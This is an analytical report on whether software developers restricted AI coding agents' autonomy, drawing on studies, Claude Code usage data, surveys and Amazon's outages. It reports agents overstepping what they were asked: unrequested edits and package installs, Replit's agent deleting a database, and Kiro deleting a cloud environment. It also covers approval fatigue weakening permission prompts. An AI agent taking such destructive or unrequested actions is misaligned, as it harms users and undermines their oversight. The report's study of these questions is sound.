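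Proposals for replacing or changing the pull request usually address only part of the problem. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* identifies five functions of the pull request, including grouping changes for testing and giving people a place to discuss them, and finds that most of the responses it reviews take over or restrict just one. For example, limiting who may submit code would reduce the number of patches without making any of them easier to understand.

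### Overreach or sheer volume

Most of the extra review work in shared projects probably comes from the volume of code. At He and colleagues' company, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled while the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Treating the median as typical, the number of lines per reviewer rose to about

$$2.0 \times \frac{61}{35} \approx 3.5$$

times its earlier level. Suppose a fifth of the lines at this company were unneeded, which matches the higher of the two shares that Goel and colleagues found for agents' program code. If the agents had never written those lines, each reviewer would still have faced about 2.8 times as many lines as before. Human developers' patches contained about as much unneeded code, so even this overstates how much of the increase agents caused by adding things nobody needed.

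Counting lines could understate the extra work overreach causes, however, because unexplained edits take longer to check. In the 90-line example, the colleague spent more time working out why four edits were there than reading the whole diff. Overreach also matters more to the person running the agent, who often has to find and remove stray edits before anyone else sees them. METR's participants did this work, which would not show up in a study of pull requests.

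Some of the burden is avoidable. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* recommends giving an agent one small, self-contained task at a time, so that each pull request has a single purpose. It also recommends writing down a project's conventions for the agent in advance, since mismatched style accounted for 23.4% of people's revisions to agents' pull requests. Missing documentation accounted for 29.0% and missing tests for 16.4%. Many reviewers thus wanted the kind of additions that one Cursor user had resented. Telling agents to change as little as possible would save reviewers reading time, but they would have to request more of these additions.

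Automated review can handle some of the volume, as it did at He and colleagues' company, but companies cannot rely on it to catch overreach. In the *Adversarial Review* case, the AI reviewer's question led to the unnecessary edits. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, set targets for how much code people review and how closely, and track the code that nobody reads any more.

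## Whether developers gave agents less autonomy

The company that He and colleagues studied let a growing share of code through without human review, so its agents gained autonomy during the supposed backlash. That doesn't show what developers elsewhere did. "Giving agents less autonomy" can also refer to what developers say about how they work, the settings and habits they actually use, or what their employers require, and these can differ. A developer might say in a survey that they never leave an agent alone but still switch on auto-approve, while their company requires a senior colleague to sign off on the result.

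### How experienced developers say they keep control

Between August and October 2025, soon after Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 others for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). All participants had at least three years of professional experience.

The developers controlled agents mainly through planning. Eleven of the 13 settled the design before the agent wrote any code, either by writing a plan themselves or by revising the agent's draft. Two of them had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent do more than six at a time. The median was 1.8 steps per prompt. One developer listed three steps in a long prompt and ended by telling the agent to do only the first.

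Nine of the 13 developers were working in their own fields, and they reviewed every change. Three others had taken on unfamiliar tasks and did not necessarily read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tested the program. Two of these three refused to let the agent install extra packages. The last developer wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain the project. He was annoyed when it made an unrequested edit to a file he was working on.

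The survey respondents described in their own words which tasks suited agents. Huang and colleagues sorted the answers and counted how many respondents called agents suitable or unsuitable for each kind of task.

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive work | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| High-level planning | 13 | 23 |
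| Old or existing code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive work | 0 | 8 |

Respondents restricted agents even though they liked using them. None said that agents were fit to work entirely on their own. They rated their enjoyment of coding with agents, compared with coding without them, at 5.1 out of 6.

Eight of the 13 developers said that agents might do more than asked, for example by creating extra files, rewriting whole sections or installing unneeded packages. This isn't among the four reasons that Huang and colleagues give for avoiding vibe coding, which would all apply even to an agent that never exceeded a request. The reasons are that agents don't reliably follow good engineering principles, production software has real users, fixed requirements leave little room for exploration, and failures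 in unfamiliar areas take a long time to repair.

The study also can't show that developers had tightened their control, because it has no earlier measurement. One respondent described the opposite, saying that tasks had to be quite small a few months earlier, but newer models could handle larger ones. The researchers found survey respondents through the GitHub pages of AI tools and related projects, so they were unlikely to reach people who had given up on agents. The 13 developers may also have reviewed more carefully than usual because researchers were watching.

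Two qualitative studies from 2025 suggest that how much control developers keep varies from task to task. *Good Vibrations?* describes developers moving between delegating work to the AI and creating code jointly with it, depending on how much they trust it. Its posts and interviews were collected between late May and early July, so they too predate the Replit deletion. *Vibe Coding*, by Sarkar and Drosos, found that programmers' trust was "granular" and changed as they worked. It grew with each successful result and depended on continued checking. A developer could therefore stop trusting an agent with databases while trusting it more with tests, and a single survey answer about trust would hide both changes.

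### Auto-approval and interruptions in Claude Code

Usage records show what people do, which can differ from what they say they do. The most detailed records come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of the company's own customers. Claude Code asks permission for each action by default, but users can switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

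Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, stopping it while it was working in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. The two trends seem contradictory at first, since one suggests more trust in the agent and the other suggests less.

Auto-approval and interruptions can both increase when developers move from approving each step to monitoring the agent as it works. In the parse_date example, a developer who approves each step sees a request to edit the settings file and declines it. A developer using auto-approve sees the edit appear and presses the stop key. Both object to the same edit, but only the second has to interrupt a running agent.

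We can work out how much of the rise this shift would explain. Let *a* be the percentage of turns that people interrupt when they approve each step, and *b* the percentage when they auto-approve. If neither rate depends on experience, and shares of sessions stand in for shares of turns, then

$$0.8a + 0.2b = 5, \qquad 0.6a + 0.4b = 9$$

The solution is *a* = 1 and *b* = 21, so people would have to interrupt 21 times as often under auto-approve as under step-by-step approval. Some gap is likely, but one this large suggests that something else contributed. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

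Few interruptions were clearly about overreach. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions were labeled "slow, hanging, or excessive", which groups agents that did too much with agents that did nothing. Some corrections may also have concerned unrequested edits, but the categories don't count those separately.

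The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew too. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so the increase reflects only the most ambitious uses of the product. Anthropic doesn't break these lengths down by users' experience.

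#### Did individual users change?

The rise in auto-approval with experience doesn't prove that individuals became more trusting, because people who dislike a tool tend to stop using it. Imagine 100 new users, of whom 20 auto-approve everything and 80 never do. If 15 of the 20 and 20 of the 80 are still there after 750 sessions, the share who auto-approve is

$$\frac{15}{15 + 20} \approx 43\%$$

although nobody has changed their settings. The numbers of people who stay are invented, but the result matches Anthropic's figure. The company also points out that some newcomers may have wanted auto-approval from the start and taken a while to configure it.

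A larger gap is that Anthropic's figures on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and its figures on turn length begin in the same month. If developers tightened control in the spring because of Claude 3.7, or in July because of Replit, and relaxed it again by the autumn, these figures would not show it.

### How much control a permission prompt gives

Step-by-step approval limits an agent's autonomy only if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The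 refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers whose own databases are at stake may do better because they have more to lose. That difference less easily explains the decline within a session, which fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to TechRadar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, regards developers' scepticism as "a critical safeguard" now that agents act more independently, but that safeguard may weaken after a developer has approved many requests.

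If many users were approving prompts without reading them, switching to auto-approve barely changed how closely they supervised the agent. The recorded rise in auto-approval may therefore overstate the rise in autonomy.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Anthropic's agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A rejection may only mean that the user wanted to refine the plan. Still, the higher rejection rate for plans is consistent with the habits of Huang and colleagues' participants, and with Baumann and colleagues' finding that users often interrupted an agent just as it left planning mode. Some developers seem to have shifted their control over agents to the start of a task.

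By June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The share is likely to keep rising even if users don't become more trusting, because few will bother to delete their rules.

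On 14 August, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers who had not chosen another setting. In this mode, a separate automated check reviews each action instead of the user and blocks any it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. This gives the agent more autonomy if the user previously read every prompt, but less if the user bypassed them. The new default makes later records harder to interpret, since a session without manual approval may now reflect Anthropic's choice more than the user's.

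### More agent use and more vibe-coded sessions

Developers can also give agents less autonomy by not using them, but few seem to have gone back to autocomplete or chat. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of developers using only those tools fell by more than half.

| Use of agents at work | 2025 survey | April 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 14% | 37% |
| Weekly | 9% | 13% |
| Monthly or less often | 8% | 9% |
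| No, but plan to | 17% | 4% |
| No, only other AI tools | 37% | 16% |
| No AI tools of any kind | 14% | 21% |

Only the last row fits a backlash. It could mean that some people stopped using AI completely, but the April survey was small and reached a different mix of people. The larger annual surveys suggest the opposite. About 21.5% of respondents did not use AI tools in development in 2025, and TechRadar gives 17.2% for 2026, though Stack Overflow reworded that question too.

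More people used agents, but most said they restricted them. In the April 2026 survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% said they blocked agents from making system changes without approval. About 69% used a single agent instead of several at once. Stack Overflow gives no 2025 figures for these habits, so we can't tell from this data whether developers had become stricter.

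JetBrains found even heavier use in a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. According to ITmedia's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地*, a Japanese news report, 90% used a coding agent at work at least weekly and 68% did so daily. The daily figure is nearly twice Stack Overflow's from April. Growth since then may explain some of the difference, but the two companies also reach different people. Cursor, where users had complained about Claude 3.7, fell from 18% to 12% of developers, but Claude Code rose from 18% to 39%, so Cursor's decline doesn't show that developers were abandoning agents. IT之家 adds that over half of working developers who used coding agents had used them for more than 60% of their development tasks in the past month.

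Agents also wrote a larger share of the code people committed. In the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, vibe-coded sessions rose from under 20% of all sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Over the whole period, 41% of sessions were vibe-coded, and in 25% people wrote all the committed code themselves.

Baumann and colleagues define vibe coding by the agent's share of the committed code, so these figures don't necessarily contradict the title of Huang and colleagues' study. Five of Huang and colleagues' 13 developers reviewed every change and had the agent make the corrections. If those five typed almost nothing themselves, their sessions would count as vibe coding in the Stanford dataset, however carefully they read the changes.

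Users' behaviour in the logs supports this distinction. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to classify the user in each session, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a steady goal and meticulously corrects the agent's work. This type was also the most common in vibe-coded sessions, at about 37%. People kept 65% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 56% when they wrote part of the code themselves. The researchers note that people may have kept more because the code suited the task better or because they were less critical, and that these causes can't be separated using the logs.

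### Amazon's outages and employers' rules

Employers can restrict agents even when developers would prefer not to, and Amazon is the best-known example. In December 2025, a 13-hour outage hit part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Financial Times attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to Tech Brew (2026), Kiro took down AWS after "deleting and then recreating" part of its environment.

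Amazon gives a different account. It told The Stack that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, and led to no customer inquiries. It said an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorization before acting by default. The company calls this "user error, not AI error" in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, and says any developer tool could have caused the same problem. Employees told the Financial Times that it was at least the second recent disruption involving the company's AI tools, and one called the outages "entirely foreseeable".

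The accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Amazon explained why the agent was able to delete the environment, while the Financial Times reported what the agent did with that access. Neither account establishes what the engineer asked for, or whether Kiro requested and received authorization. The deletion could have been an overeager action, a bad way of doing what the engineer wanted, or a step the engineer approved without reading.

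AWS responded with what it called "mandatory peer review for production access". This restricts access, as does Replit's separation of development databases from live ones. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers agents as well as people.

A further dispute began in March 2026, after outages at Amazon's online store. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for a meeting of engineers described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the incidents' characteristics. The note listed new use of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established" as a contributing factor. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level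 engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes.

According to Fortune (2026), Amazon denies that junior and mid-level engineers need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. The company also said that only one of the incidents discussed involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. Articles that present the sign-off rule as settled fact leave out this denial. Amazon has not published a policy text that would settle the matter.

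Even if the rule exists, it restricts engineers more than agents. An agent could still edit as many files as before, and the senior engineer would see the changes only at the end. The rule would also give the most experienced engineers more to review. According to the briefing note, the problem was a lack of established safeguards for AI-assisted changes, whether or not anyone had requested those changes.

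Other employers gave agents more room while keeping a check at the end.

- Uber attributed more than 70% of its change requests to agents in a technical note of August 2026, according to Libnanews. The company still planned for people to validate changes or take over cases that an agent referred to them.
- Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs agents overnight in Claude Code's auto mode and reviews finished pull requests in the morning.
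- Garner Health, a healthcare company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.
- Gusto, which sells payroll software, adopted auto mode because fatigue with prompts was pushing engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. Since mid-May, the automated check has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions.

Anthropic chose the last three examples to promote auto mode, and Uber was describing its own systems, so we can't infer from them what a typical employer does. Gusto's case is still useful because the company tightened control in practice. Its engineers had been giving agents more autonomy than the company wanted, and requiring them to approve every action would probably have made that worse.

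### Why autonomy widened

Most of the available evidence from late 2025 onwards suggests that developers gave agents more autonomy but kept human control at the planning stage and before release. The records can look the same whether developers trusted agents more or were merely tired of permission prompts.

Better models are a plausible cause. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Anthropic used Claude to judge success, and its staff aren't typical users. Anthropic notes that the longest turns lengthened smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. It suggests that several factors may have contributed, including experienced users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. But the increase would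 also be smooth if people adopted each new model at different times, so better models could still be the main cause.

Better safeguards explain less of the early change, because auto-approval was already rising with users' experience months before auto mode became the default. They may explain more of what happened later. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison covers only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to share data, so it doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use or show that auto mode caused the difference.

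Commercial pressure affects both the companies that use agents and the vendors that sell them. The company that He and colleagues describe told staff to double their output, and other employers ranked people by how much they used AI. In Stack Overflow's April survey, half of senior executives used agents every day, compared with 40% of full-stack developers, so some of the managers who set such targets are enthusiasts themselves. Vendors also benefit when agents run for longer. Anthropic reports that auto mode users in companies produced about 25% more pull requests, but early adopters may already have been more productive or more ambitious.

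New users may also have replaced cautious ones. To see how this could matter, let *A* be the share of all sessions that use auto-approve, *w*ᵤ the share of sessions that belong to user *u*, and *a*ᵤ how often that user auto-approves. The change between two dates splits into two parts:

$$\Delta A = \sum_u w_u\,\Delta a_u + \sum_u a_u'\,\Delta w_u$$

where *a*ᵤ′ is the later value. The first sum measures people changing their habits, and the second measures changes in who is using the tool. In Claude Code the number of users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and newcomers auto-approve less than experienced users do. Their arrival should have pulled the average down, so it can't explain an overall rise there. In the Stanford dataset the second sum could be large, because the collection roughly tripled in size between April and September as new projects joined.

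Different data would help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Better models | The same person auto-approves more after switching models, on similar tasks |
| Better safeguards | Autonomy rises when a safeguard arrives, with the model unchanged |
| Commercial pressure | Autonomy rises after a company mandate, but trust does not |
| Change of users | The average rises while each person's habits stay the same |
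| Fatigue | People approve faster and less selectively as prompts accumulate |

Anthropic could test the effect of auto mode without running a new experiment, because it made it the default for small teams before large companies. If the two groups had followed similar trends until then, a gap that opened in late August would probably come from the change. Other companies could do the same with their own staged releases.

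None of these comparisons would establish whether overreach led developers to give agents less autonomy. Researchers would have to follow individual developers before and after an agent made an unrequested change, and see whether they switched off auto-approve, gave the agent smaller tasks or stopped using it. They would also need a comparison group whose agent had written faulty code instead, since any bad experience might make a person more careful for a few days. Anthropic has records that link users' settings to their sessions over time, and the public logs contain the complaints, but nobody has published such a study.
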